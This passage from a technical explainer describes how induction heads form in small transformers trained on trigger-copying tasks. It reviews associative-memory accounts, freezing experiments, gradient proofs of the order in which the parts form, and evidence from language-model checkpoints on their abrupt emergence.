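Fixing the embeddings keeps them random and therefore nearly orthogonal. Fixing the query matrices removes a redundancy, since attention scores depend only on the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ and many pairs of matrices have the same product. The value matrices can stay random because later layers only need to recognise the remapped vectors. $W_O^2$ must be trained because it has to produce unembeddings, which are random vectors unrelated to anything the attention head reads. The model therefore has to learn which unembedding to produce for each vector the head reads.

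With $d = 128$, this leaves 65,536 trainable parameters. The simplified model is still far from linear, because the attention weights depend on $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ through softmaxes, and the second layer's input includes the first layer's output.

### The induction head on one short sequence

In the example sequence "a t q e s t", "t" is a trigger and "q" is its output, so the model should predict "q" next. The first layer contains a fixed random map, $\Phi = W_O^1 W_V^1$.

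At the start, the residual stream at position 3 is $w_E(\text{q}) + p_3$. The first layer has a previous-token head, which makes every position attend to the one before it. Position 3 therefore attends to position 2, and the head adds $\Phi\,(w_E(\text{t}) + p_2)$ to the stream at position 3. That stream now contains the embedding of its own character, "q", and the remapped embedding of the previous character, "t".

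The second layer attends from position 6, the last "t". Its query contains $w_E(\text{t})$, and the key-query matrix gives a high score to any position whose stream contains $\Phi w_E(\text{t})$.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | a | t | q | e | s | t |
| Remapped character added by the first layer | a | a | **t** | q | e | s |
| Score from position 6 in the second layer | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

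Only position 3 matches. Positions 2 and 6 also hold a "t", but as a plain embedding. If the first layer copied "t" without remapping it, the second layer could not distinguish a position that holds "t" from one that comes after "t", and would attend to all three.

The head now copies position 3. It passes on $W_V^2 x_3$, a sum that includes $W_V^2 w_E(\text{q})$. The matrix $W_O^2$ maps this term to the unembedding $w_U(\text{q})$, which raises the score of "q" as the next character. The other terms in the sum, such as the one from the position vector, match nothing stored in $W_O^2$ and add only a little noise.

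Each trained attention matrix therefore has one memory to learn, and Bietti and colleagues write the three down as

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\,\big(\Phi\, w_E(k)\big)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^\top .$$

The previous-token memory $W_K^1$ pairs each position with the one before it, whatever characters they hold. The trigger-matching memory $W_K^2$ pairs each trigger with its own remapped copy. Here $Q$ is the set of triggers if they are fixed, or the set of all possible triggers if they are random. With random triggers, $W_K^2$ has to hold a pair for nearly every character, and the head copies after any repeated character, whether or not it is a trigger in that sequence. The output memory $W_O^2$ raises the output score of the character that the head has read. The pairing of "t" with the "q" that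 follows it exists only in the residual stream while the model processes this sequence, and is not stored in any of the three matrices.

The circuit as written has every coefficient equal to 1, and it would barely work. In a sequence of 256 characters, if the right position scores 1 and the others score 0, the right position gets a softmax weight of $e/(e + 255)$, about 1%. Multiplying the key-query matrices by 10 raises this to 99%. So training has to make the coefficients large as well as put them on the right pairs.

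### Copying and bigrams in competition

The fourth memory is in the feed-forward matrix, which can store the bigram statistics as

$$W_F = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \log \pi_b(j|i).$$

Given the current character $i$, the matrix produces the score $\log \pi_b(j|i)$ for each candidate $j$, and the softmax converts these scores into the probabilities $\pi_b(j|i)$. With 128 dimensions for 65 characters, the matrix can store the scores for every pair of characters.

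The feed-forward layer and the induction head both add their outputs to the residual stream, and after a trigger they usually predict different characters. If the triggers are fixed, one can leave them out of the sum for $W_F$, so that the head alone determines the prediction after a trigger. This doesn't work with random triggers, because the same character can follow the bigram statistics in one sequence and break them in another.

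Wang and Sato worked out the total for a hand-built model of this kind. When the attention is sharp, the score of $v$ after the character $q$ is roughly

$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi_b(v|q) + \tau\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')},$$

where $f(v)$ counts how often $v$ has followed $q$ so far in the sequence, and $\tau$ is the strength of the output memory. For illustration, let the bigram probability of "h" after "t" be 0.3 and that of "q" be 0.0001. Their logarithms are $-1.2$ and $-9.2$. Even if every earlier "t" in the sequence had "q" after it, "q" wins only if $\tau$ is above 8.

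Wang and Sato also tested this on a model trained on pairs of capitals and countries. They gave it prompts in which one capital appeared with two different partners, neither of which the model had learned in training. The more often one partner appeared, the more often the model predicted it, and the more common prediction switched from one partner to the other where the two counts were about equal. Sometimes the model gave a third answer that it had learned in training, mostly when the counts were equal or very unequal.

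In the Shakespeare task, Bietti and colleagues found that the trained model usually follows the induction head, but tends to follow the bigram statistics when the head's candidate is already among the top bigram predictions. This is close to the best way to predict this data. Suppose "t" has a one in ten chance of being a trigger in a given sequence, and the model has seen it once, followed by "h", which has a bigram probability of 0.3. If "t" were a trigger, "h" would have followed with probability only 1/65, so by Bayes' rule the chance that "t" is a trigger drops to 0.6%, and the bigram statistics are the better guide. If "q" had followed instead, with a bigram probability of 0.0001, the chance would have risen to 94%.

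### Measuring each memory separately

In-context accuracy is a poor guide to how the circuit forms, because it stays low until all three attention memories work together. Bietti and colleagues therefore test each matrix by itself, with a recall probe. For a target memory $W_* = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} v_j u_i^\top$, where $M$ is the list of pairs, the recall of a trained matrix $\hat W$ is

$$R(\hat W, W_*) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \mathbf 1\Big\{ \arg\max_{j'} v_{j'}^\top \hat W u_i = j \Big\}.$$

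Recall is the share of pairs for which the right partner scores highest. If $W_O^2$ maps 52 of the 65 remapped characters to their own unembeddings, its recall is 0.8. A random matrix would score about 0.015. For $W_F$ the target is a table of probabilities, so the probe computes the predicted distribution $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U W_F w_E(k))$ for each character $k$, where $W_U$ stacks the unembeddings. It then averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from $\pi_b(\cdot|k)$ over the characters. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

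The recall probe depends only on which score is highest, not on the size of its lead. A key-query matrix whose correct scores are 0.1 and whose wrong scores are 0 has perfect recall, but its attention is almost uniform. High recall therefore means the matrix stores the right pairs, though perhaps too weakly to affect the predictions.

Training used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Each step used 512 newly generated sequences of 256 characters, so the model could not raise its accuracy by memorising sequences.

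### Freezing one part at a time

To find out which memory depends on which, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer and trained only on the characters that follow a trigger, starting with the trigger's second occurrence. The three attention memories can solve this part of the task completely. The researchers then ran four versions of the training for 1,000 steps each, holding some of the matrices at their initial values for the first 300 steps.

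| Frozen for the first 300 steps | Result |
|---|---|
| $W_O^2$ | The two key-query matrices learn nothing while it is frozen |
| $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ | $W_O^2$ learns the right pairs, but accuracy stays low |
| $W_K^2$ | $W_K^1$ is hard to learn |
| $W_K^1$ | $W_K^2$ is easier to learn |

The output memory has to form first. It can form without useful attention because untrained key-query matrices spread attention almost evenly, so the head passes on an average of the whole sequence. This average depends on which characters have occurred but not on their order, so the model predicts badly. But the average always includes the correct output, and over many sequences this is enough for $W_O^2$ to learn which unembedding belongs to which character.

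The key-query matrices begin to learn only once $W_O^2$ works, because better attention then lowers the loss. While $W_O^2$ is random, attending to the right position improves the prediction no more than attending to a wrong one. The second layer's key-query matrix is easier to learn first, although Bietti and colleagues found that training the two together seems to help, possibly because each improves the signal for the other. The circuit therefore forms from the output backwards, and they also derive this order mathematically for a simplified case.

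A similar order appears on at least one quite different task. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to recognise whether a string contains a particular symbol, and saw the output weights separate before the attention weights did. They also proved that updating the attention weights once and then training only the output layer fails.

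### Early positions before late ones

Recall for the previous-token memory $W_K^1$ rises much faster over the first 64 positions than over the whole sequence. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this is because the previous-token head only needs to work for the first occurrence of each trigger. Once the position after that occurrence carries the remapped trigger, the second layer can attend to that position for the rest of the sequence. First occurrences mostly come early, so most of the gradient goes to early positions.

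To see how far this lag goes, Wang and Sato trained a similar model on sequences of 256 characters. Its previous-token memory failed on most positions between 128 and 256. Lack of space is probably not the cause, since the memory needs to store only 255 pairs and, with $d = 128$, the formula for a plain sum of random pairs allows about 350. That formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes independent random inputs and outputs, but here both are neighbouring positions from one list. A shortage of training signal explains the pattern better, because a shortage of space would not affect late positions in particular.

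The gap in the memory matters whenever a trigger first appears in the second half of a sequence. The first layer then fails to mark the output token, so the second layer finds no match and the model misses a pattern in the context.

Encoding relative positions removes most of the problem. Wang and Sato replaced the absolute vectors $p_t$ with relative ones, so that a single vector $r_{-1}$ stands for "one place back" wherever the head is in the sequence. The first layer then needs to learn one pair per character, between the character's embedding and $r_{-1}$, and every position in every sequence helps to train it. The trained matrix stored over 90% of these pairs. When they trained both models on sequences of 128 and tested them on sequences of 256, accuracy fell from 83% to 79% with absolute positions and rose from 87% to 90% with relative ones.

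The relative version does not work for tokens that never occurred in training, because its previous-token memory uses the character embeddings, whereas a memory that pairs absolute positions works for any token.

### All four matrices together

With the feed-forward layer restored and all four matrices training on every character, the model learns the bigram statistics first. The loss on ordinary characters and the divergence of $W_F$ from the true bigrams both fall quickly in the first steps. The recall of $W_O^2$ also rises early, but in-context accuracy improves only slightly, as expected from the freezing runs. The model becomes good at copying later, after the slower key-query matrices have formed.

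For a while, the model predicts the character after a trigger mostly as if it were ordinary text. Many more characters contribute to the bigram signal than to the copying signal, and the model can learn bigrams by training a single matrix. Copying needs three matrices, and two of them can't start learning until the third has made progress. Larger language models also form induction heads only after learning simpler statistics such as bigrams. In those models the induction heads form abruptly and early in training, and the explanation may involve more than these two factors.

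### Which data make copying easier to learn

In-context learning was considerably slower when there were fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when the triggers were random instead of fixed. The recall probes suggest two different bottlenecks. Few or rare triggers seem to slow the learning of $W_O^2$, since each sequence then contains fewer output tokens to learn from. Random triggers seem to slow the learning of the key-query matrices instead. Any character may be a trigger, so $W_K^2$ has to store many more pairs, and each pair appears less often in training. Bietti and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it, for example by giving a model with rare triggers a ready-made $W_O^2$.

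The choice of output tokens affected how well the copying generalised. In most runs the generator drew the outputs uniformly from all 65 characters. In others it drew them from the bigram distribution, so a trigger's output was usually a character that often followed it in ordinary text. Models trained on uniform outputs did well on both kinds of test sequence, while those trained on bigram outputs lost accuracy when the test outputs were uniform. One likely reason is that, with bigram outputs, some characters rarely serve as outputs in training, so their pairs in $W_O^2$ stay weak, and the feed-forward layer can often predict the output without copying. Training on uniform outputs took little extra time.

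A model can also learn the wrong copying rule. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) show this in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* with an adapted version of the trigger task. Each training sequence has $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger and its output, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, and the trigger again. Because the two gaps are equal, the output is always at the middle position. If $\ell = 3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the output is at position 5. The model can reach perfect training accuracy by learning either an induction head or to attend from position 9 to position 5, but only the induction head still works when the gaps differ.

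Their model has one layer, and the embedding at each position already includes the previous token, so the first layer's job is done by construction. They proved that after one gradient step on the value matrix and one on the key-query matrix, the latter contains both rules as outer products, and the stronger one prevails. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$. Each gap has its own positional pair, with a strength of about $q_\ell/\ell$, whereas all gaps strengthen the same induction pair. What matters is the ratio of the strongest positional pair to the total:

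$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ is 1 if every sequence has the same gap and 0.27 if the gaps are spread evenly from 3 to 8. With two possible triggers, Kawata and colleagues found that the positional rule dominated the trained matrix when $R$ was 1, and the induction rule dominated when $R$ was 0.27. The model generalises to unequal gaps if $R$ is below a threshold proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, where $N_{\text{trg}}$ is the number of possible trigger tokens. As the gaps became more varied, a three-layer transformer with all its parameters trained jointly also shifted from the positional rule to the induction rule, though less sharply.

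More triggers made copying faster to learn in the Shakespeare task but make it harder here because the two studies count triggers differently. Bietti and colleagues varied the number of triggers in each sequence, so more triggers meant more examples of copying per sequence. Each sequence of Kawata and colleagues has a single trigger, drawn from $N_{\text{trg}}$ candidates, so more candidates means fewer examples of each. This is closer to using random triggers in the Shakespeare task, which also slowed learning. The positional shortcut could hardly have arisen in the Shakespeare task, because the triggers appear at irregular positions.

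### Where the hand-written memories stop fitting

Late in joint training, the probes for $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ get slightly worse, though the model may not. The probes measure agreement with memories that Bietti and colleagues wrote down in advance, in which $W_F$ responds only to the current character. But the feed-forward layer comes after the second attention layer, so its input also includes the induction head's output. This output is mostly noise early in training. Once the head works, $W_F$ can use it, especially with random triggers, where the right prediction depends on whether the head's candidate is plausible as an ordinary bigram. Bietti and colleagues suggest that $W_F$ learns to use this output, and that the two matrices then divide the computation in a way their formulas do not describe. They did not identify what the matrices store instead.

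So the account in terms of separate memories fits best while the circuit is forming. It becomes less exact once the parts can adapt to one another, even in a model with four trained matrices that was built to be easy to interpret.

Bietti and colleagues also tried architectures closer to real transformers, with trained embeddings, non-linear feed-forward layers, layer normalisation (which rescales the vectors in the residual stream) and four attention heads. Training looked broadly similar, but each matrix no longer had one clear role, since several heads can share a role and a trained embedding can take over part of a matrix's role. More layers add another difficulty because there may be several ways to build an induction circuit. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that the random initial weights determine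 which of the competing circuits emerges.

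## Why does gradient descent build the circuit from the output backwards?

In the freezing runs, the key-query matrices learned nothing until the output memory had formed. Bietti and colleagues trace this order to the gradients. A matrix gets a useful gradient only if the parts between it and the output already pass on some signal, so learning starts at the output and works back towards the input. They prove this for a heavily simplified version of the trigger task.

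### Averaging cancels what does not predict the answer

The earlier derivation of the gradient for a single matrix still works when the input is a sum $x$ of many vectors, most of them irrelevant to the answer. For one training example with answer $y$, gradient descent adds a multiple of

$$\sum_k \big[\mathbf 1\{y=k\} - \hat p(k|x)\big]\, w_U(k)\, x^\top .$$

Now average over the data. The term $\mathbf 1\{y=k\}\,x$ averages to $p(k)\,\mu_k$, where $p(k)$ is the frequency of answer $k$ and $\mu_k$ is the mean input among the examples with that answer. This gives the second lemma of Bietti and colleagues:

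$$-\nabla L(W) = \sum_k p(k)\, w_U(k)\,(\mu_k - \hat\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \hat\mu_k = \frac{\mathbb E[\hat p(k|x)\,x]}{p(k)} .$$

The vector $\hat\mu_k$ is also a mean input, but it weights each input by the probability that the model gives to $k$. An untrained model gives all $N$ answers the same probability, so if the answers are equally common, $\hat\mu_k$ is the overall mean $\bar x$. The first step then pairs each unembedding $w_U(k)$ with $\mu_k - \bar x$. Any part of the input whose average is the same for every answer cancels in this difference.

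Suppose the model has to recover a token $y$ from $x = w_E(y) + p_t$, where the position $t$ is random and has nothing to do with $y$. A single example gives no hint that the position is irrelevant, since $p_t$ is as long as the token's embedding. But the mean input for answer $k$ is $w_E(k) + \bar p$, the overall mean is $\bar w_E + \bar p$, and the average position $\bar p$ cancels. One step of size $\eta$ from zero gives

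$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k w_U(k)\,\big(w_E(k) - \bar w_E\big)^\top .$$

With orthonormal vectors, after one step the right token scores $\frac{\eta}{N}(1 - \frac1N)$ and every other token scores $-\frac{\eta}{N^2}$. These scores are the same at every position, including positions that never occurred in training. For $N = 4$ and $\eta = 16$ they are 3 and $-1$, so the model gives the right token a probability of 0.95.

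The cancellation is exact only with infinite data. With 100 examples per answer, the average position for one answer differs from $\bar p$ by a vector about a tenth as long as a token embedding. Averaging also doesn't remove an irrelevant vector that happens to correlate with the answer, so that vector stays in the matrix, as happens in the first step of the induction-head proof.

### The simplified trigger task

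For the proof, Bietti and colleagues use one trigger $q$ per sequence and draw everything uniformly from $N$ tokens. They count the loss only on sequences of length $T$ whose last token is the second occurrence of the trigger. The first occurrence is at some position $t_q$, so the answer is the token at $t_o = t_q + 1$.

They also leave out the feed-forward layer, reasoning that it learns the bigram statistics quickly and that most of the remaining loss then comes from the triggers. The three attention memories start at zero, and each takes one gradient step, starting with the output memory $W_O^2$, followed by the second layer's key-query matrix and then the first layer's.

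### The output memory learns from an average

While the key-query matrices are zero, attention is uniform and $W_O^2$ receives the average of the whole context. In sequences whose answer is $k$, position $t_o$ always holds $k$, while the trigger, its position and the other tokens have the same distribution as in all sequences. By the lemma, the step keeps only the difference at $t_o$, so it pairs $w_U(k)$ with the remapped embedding $W_V^2 w_E(k)$, as the hand-written memory does. The strength of this pairing is about $c_O = \eta/(NT)$, which is $T$ times smaller than in the position example because the answer is only one of the $T$ tokens in the average.

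The step also stores an unwanted second association for each token in $W_O^2$. The first layer's attention is uniform too, so every position from $t_o$ onwards carries a weak, remapped copy of the answer. These copies correlate with the answer and do not cancel. If the answer is equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence, the unwanted association is about as strong as the correct one. Bietti and colleagues suggest that training may remove it once attention sharpens.

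As in the freezing runs, this memory alone predicts badly. It raises the score of every token in the context by the same amount, except the trigger, which appears twice and gets twice the increase.

### Attention in the second layer

Write $A_2$ for the second layer's key-query matrix $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $X$ for the whole sequence. Its gradient at zero is

$$-\nabla_{A_2} L = \mathbb E\Big[\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T g_t\,(x_t - \bar x)\,x_T^\top\Big], \qquad g_t = \sum_k \big[\mathbf 1\{y=k\} - \hat p(k|X)\big]\, w_U(k)^\top W_O^2 W_V^2\, x_t .$$

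$g_t$ measures the benefit of attending more to position $t$, which is how much that position would raise the right answer's score compared with the other scores, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If $W_O^2$ is zero, every $g_t$ is zero and so is the gradient, and if $W_O^2$ is random, the $g_t$ are random too. Once $W_O^2$ holds the right pairs, $g_t$ is about $c_O(1 - \frac1N)$ at a position that holds the answer and $-c_O/N$ elsewhere. The step therefore pairs the query, which contains the trigger's embedding, with whatever the key at $t_o$ has more of than the average key.

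It has more of the remapped trigger, even though no previous-token head exists yet. With uniform attention, the first layer gives each position an equal mixture of all tokens up to and including that position. In the sequence "a t q e s t", the remapped "t" makes up these shares of the mixture:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | a | t | **q** | e | s | t |
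| Share of remapped "t" | 0 | 0.50 | **0.33** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The average share is 0.27. The answer's position has a higher share because the trigger has just occurred and few other tokens dilute it. This small excess, generally of order $1/T$, is enough for the gradient to strengthen the pairing of each trigger with its own remapped copy.

The proof works only if this signal outweighs the error from the other tokens, which Bietti and colleagues bound at order $T/N$. The guarantee therefore holds only if the vocabulary size $N$ is much larger than $T^2$. In their experiments $N$ was 65 and $T$ was 256, which makes $T^2$ 65,536, so the theorem does not cover the experiments it is meant to explain. They call the bound crude and expect a finer analysis to improve it.

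### The previous-token head comes last

The model still predicts badly because the largest share of remapped "t" in the table is at position 2, the trigger itself. The second layer therefore attends most to the trigger, and the model tends to predict "t" again. To fix this, the first layer has to mark position 3 more strongly than position 2.

Let $c_K$ be the strength with which the second layer now matches a trigger to its remapped copy. More attention from position $t$ to position $s$ in the first layer helps only if $t$ holds the answer and $s$ holds the trigger, which means $s = t - 1$. For the first layer's key-query matrix $A_1$, the step gives

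$$p_s^\top A_1\, p_t \;\propto\; \frac{c_O\, c_K}{t}\; P(t_q = t-1)\,\Big(\mathbf 1\{s = t-1\} - \frac1t\Big), \qquad s \le t,$$

plus an error of relative order $1/N$. This is the previous-token memory. Its strength contains the product $c_O c_K$, so if either of the other two memories is missing, the gradient carries no signal. The second layer doesn't depend on the first in the same way, because uniform attention already leaves a trace of the previous token.

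The previous-token memory formed later for late positions partly because most triggers first occur early. The factor $1/t$ suggests a second reason. In the simplified task, the first occurrence is about equally likely at any position, but the pair for position 200 still gets a tenth of the gradient of the pair for position 20 because uniform attention gives each earlier token a smaller weight at late positions. Late pairs would then take longer to rise above the random starting weights.

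Bietti and colleagues chose the order of the three steps, but the same order follows from their formulas if all three matrices start at exactly zero and train together. The first gradient step then changes only $W_O^2$, the second also changes $A_2$, and $A_1$ first changes in the third. This argument does not establish which matrix finishes learning first.

### What the three steps assume

The proof averages over infinite data and treats the fixed embeddings as orthogonal. Each matrix takes a single gradient step, which has to be large enough to make the attention sharp. The proof also limits each matrix's input to the relevant part of the residual stream. In the second step, the keys contain only the first layer's output, while the queries and values contain only the original embeddings. In the third step, the first layer matches positions and copies tokens, and a linear approximation replaces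 the second layer's softmax. Bietti and colleagues checked the output step numerically with finite data and dimension.

Three later analyses relax some of these assumptions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses continuous training instead of single steps. Musat and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, extend its approach to a wide class of tasks. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) add several attention heads, a feed-forward layer and normalisation, and find that the circuit forms in a different order.

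| Analysis | How the parts train | Already in place at the start | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | one step each, in turn | embeddings, value maps | output, second attention, first attention |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | together | separate slots for each layer's output | output, second attention, first attention |
| Musat and colleagues | together | embeddings, output-value maps | memorised pairs before the induction head; no theorem on its three parts |
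| Chen and colleagues | one group at a time | copying to the output, weak matching, heads tilted towards their tokens | feed-forward, first attention, second attention |

### Training confined to 19 dimensions

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the model reads $m$ item–label pairs, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. The vectors are new in every sequence, so memorising pairs doesn't help. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the input and each layer's output stay separate. The model has $28D^2$ weights for vectors of length $D$ and is trained on squared error.

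The paper proves that training from zero on infinite data never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace, however large $D$ is. The proof uses the fact that the data have no preferred direction, so multiplying all items and labels by the same orthogonal matrix $E$ (a rotation or reflection) does not change their distribution. It therefore does not change $G$, the block of the expected gradient that connects items to items. Working through the network shows that this multiplication turns $G$ into $E^\top G E$, so $G = E^\top G E$ for every such $E$. Flipping the sign of one coordinate then shows that the off-diagonal entries in that coordinate's row and column are zero. Swapping two coordinates shows that their diagonal entries are equal, so $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

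The identity is an associative memory, since it equals $\sum_i e_i e_i^\top$ for any orthonormal basis $\{e_i\}$. It pairs every vector with itself at equal strength, which is why it works for items that did not appear in training. Blocks that connect positions can also contain the fixed map from an item's position vector to its label's position vector. In total, the blocks have 3 adjustable strengths in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 at the output.

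In experiments, only three of the 19 became large, corresponding to the three memories of the induction head. Training these three alone gave nearly the same curves, slightly faster. For this reduced model, the paper proves that the output strength always passes one half first, then the second layer's, then the first layer's. The output strength takes time proportional to $m$, because the right label is one item in an average over the context. The other two take time proportional to $m^2$, because the second layer must learn from the weak signal that an untrained first layer provides.

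This agrees with Bietti and colleagues and no longer requires training the parts in turn. But the proof of the order assumes that the inputs are orthonormal, that the query is always about the last pair in the list, and that positions can't attend to themselves. It also sets the other 16 strengths to zero, which only the experiments justify.

### A wider class of tasks

Musat and colleagues replace the list of pairs with a list of short blocks of tokens, separated by random distances. This setup covers copying after a repeated token, matching longer phrases, and chains in which one lookup gives the key for the next. Their transformers can have any number of layers and heads. Tokens can also have fixed partners that a model could memorise, such as "Turing" for "Alan".

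The symmetry is now a relabelling of the vocabulary that keeps partners together. With centred embeddings, it leaves only two maps between tokens, one from each token to itself and one from each token to its partner. The remaining position maps go from each position to itself or to a position a few places earlier in the same block. With two layers, one head per layer and two-token blocks, the combinations of these token and position maps span a 28-dimensional subspace. If the weights start in this subspace, gradient descent on infinite data keeps them there. This is proved only for fixed output-value maps, with a sketch of the extension to trained ones. In experiments, weights that started outside the subspace moved towards it, but there is no proof that they must.

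Four of the 28 coordinates grew appreciably in a small trained model. Three formed the induction head, and the fourth was the partner map. In-context accuracy was 0.77 for the full model, 0.75 with only the three induction coordinates kept, and 0.05 or less with only two of those three kept, whichever two they were.

The theorems do not say in which order the three parts form. They do show how memorised pairs delay all of them. The partner map needs only one matrix, and in the experiments it formed first. Let $f_r$ be the share of rare tokens, which have no partner to memorise, and $f_v$ the share of common tokens that have an unusual partner in the current sequence. Once the partner map is strong, and if the vocabulary is large, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by the factor

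$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v .$$

When both shares are 10%, 19% of the gradient remains. The other examples no longer contribute because the model already predicts them correctly from memory. Repetition increases the gradient, by a factor of about $b$ if the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context.

Bietti and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they dropped the feed-forward layer, but there it helped. In their task, ordinary characters provide little training signal for copying, so when the model learns them early, most of the remaining loss comes from the triggers. Here the common pairs also appear in the context, so a model that has memorised them can no longer use them as examples to learn copying.

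### A proof with a different order

Chen and colleagues use Markov chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones, its parents, at fixed distances. Every sequence has its own transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the context. An ordinary induction head matches only the last token. In the sequence "a b c d b e a b", it retrieves both "c" and "e", because each has followed "b" once. A head that matches the last two tokens retrieves only "c", because no other token has followed "a b".

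The generalised induction head works with any set $S$ of distances. It finds all earlier places where the tokens at those distances match the current ones and averages the tokens that came next. Each head in the first attention layer copies one earlier token, the feed-forward layer multiplies the matches together so that the tokens at every distance in $S$ must match, and the second attention layer takes the average.

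Training selects the set that maximises a modified mutual information. When all histories are equally likely, its logarithm is

$$\log I(S) - |S| \log d,$$

where $I(S)$ measures how much the tokens in $S$ reveal about the next one, $|S|$ is their number and $d$ is here the vocabulary size. Adding a token to the match pays off only if it multiplies the information by more than $d$, because longer matches occur less often in the context. The model may therefore ignore a true parent that reveals little.

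Chen and colleagues train the feed-forward layer first, then the first attention layer, then the second, and prove that each stage converges. For the two attention layers, this seems to reverse the earlier order, but the starting points differ. Their second layer copies tokens straight to the output, so there is no output memory to learn. Its attention score is $a\,u^\top u'$, where $u$ and $u'$ are the feed-forward features at the two positions and $a$ is a single trainable number that starts small but positive. The second layer therefore starts with slightly higher scores for matching histories. Each first-layer head also starts with a strong bias towards the token it will copy. In the terms used above, $c_O$ and $c_K$ are both non-zero from the start.

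The feed-forward stage shows how much depends on this. The weight $c_S$ of each candidate set grows according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log c_S^2 \approx \frac{4a}{C}\,\tilde I(S) - f(t),$$

where $\tilde I$ is the modified information, $C$ is the sum of the squared weights and $f(t)$ is the same for every set. The most informative set wins because it grows fastest. With $a = 0$ no set would gain on any other, and with a negative $a$ the least informative one would win. So the proof is compatible with the rule that a part needs a working path to the output before it can learn. It supplies a weak path by assumption, and training strengthens that path last.

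Chen and colleagues train in stages mainly to make the analysis manageable, but they expect the same order when all the parameters train together. The feed-forward weights converge exponentially fast, the first attention layer polynomially, and $a$ only logarithmically. Their experiments with joint training gave similar results. The theorem requires long sequences. Its bound on the distance between the trained model and the exact generalised induction head shrinks only as $L^{-1/8}$ with sequence length $L$, a factor that is still 0.32 at 10,000 tokens.

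## Why do induction heads appear abruptly?

Induction heads seem to appear all at once in language models, although in the proofs their parts form one after another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form in a narrow window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, in models with more than one layer. For the paper's large models, this is 1–2% of the way through training. The paper identified induction heads by testing which heads copy the next token when a random sequence repeats.

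In-context learning improved in the same window. Olsson and colleagues measured it as how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of loss with natural logarithms) before the window to about 0.4 nats after it, and stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. The training loss also had a bump, a short stretch where it fell faster. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the bump.

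The changes in individual predictions look like copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Which evidence is causal

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a shared cause. For example, a model might first learn to combine its layers during the window, which would allow other mechanisms to form too. Olsson and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tried two interventions.

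The first made induction heads easier to build. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the one before it,

$$k_j \;\to\; g\,k_j + (1-g)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $g$ between 0 and 1. This does the job of the previous-token head inside a single layer. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The second intervention removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

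| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Correlational | Correlational, from about 15 checkpoints |
| Smeared keys shift both | Interventional | Interventional | Interventional, but weak |
| Removing heads lowers in-context learning | Causal | Causal | Not tested |
| Overall case that induction heads supply most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

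Removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model depends on it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Smearing the keys changes whether and when the circuit forms, so it gives better evidence that the circuit's formation produces the ability.

In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copy random sequences also match words across languages or find earlier examples of the same abstract category. These examples are suggestive, but they cover only a few selected tasks. The measure of in-context learning is also broad, and a model can use its context in several ways. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites work by Yin and Steinhardt in which a different set of heads handles learning from a few worked examples.

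### What open checkpoints have added

The window in which induction heads form varies. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) found them forming anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens into training. The paper groups them with a second kind of specialised head that also emerges suddenly, which attends along the grammatical links between words.

Aoyama and colleagues explain most of the variation by how the model is trained. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on web text and added checkpoints from Pythia, a public family of models, up to 7 billion parameters. They took the onset to be the first bend in the curve of the best head's attention to the correct token. If each update uses $b$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the onset comes after about

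$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{b^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

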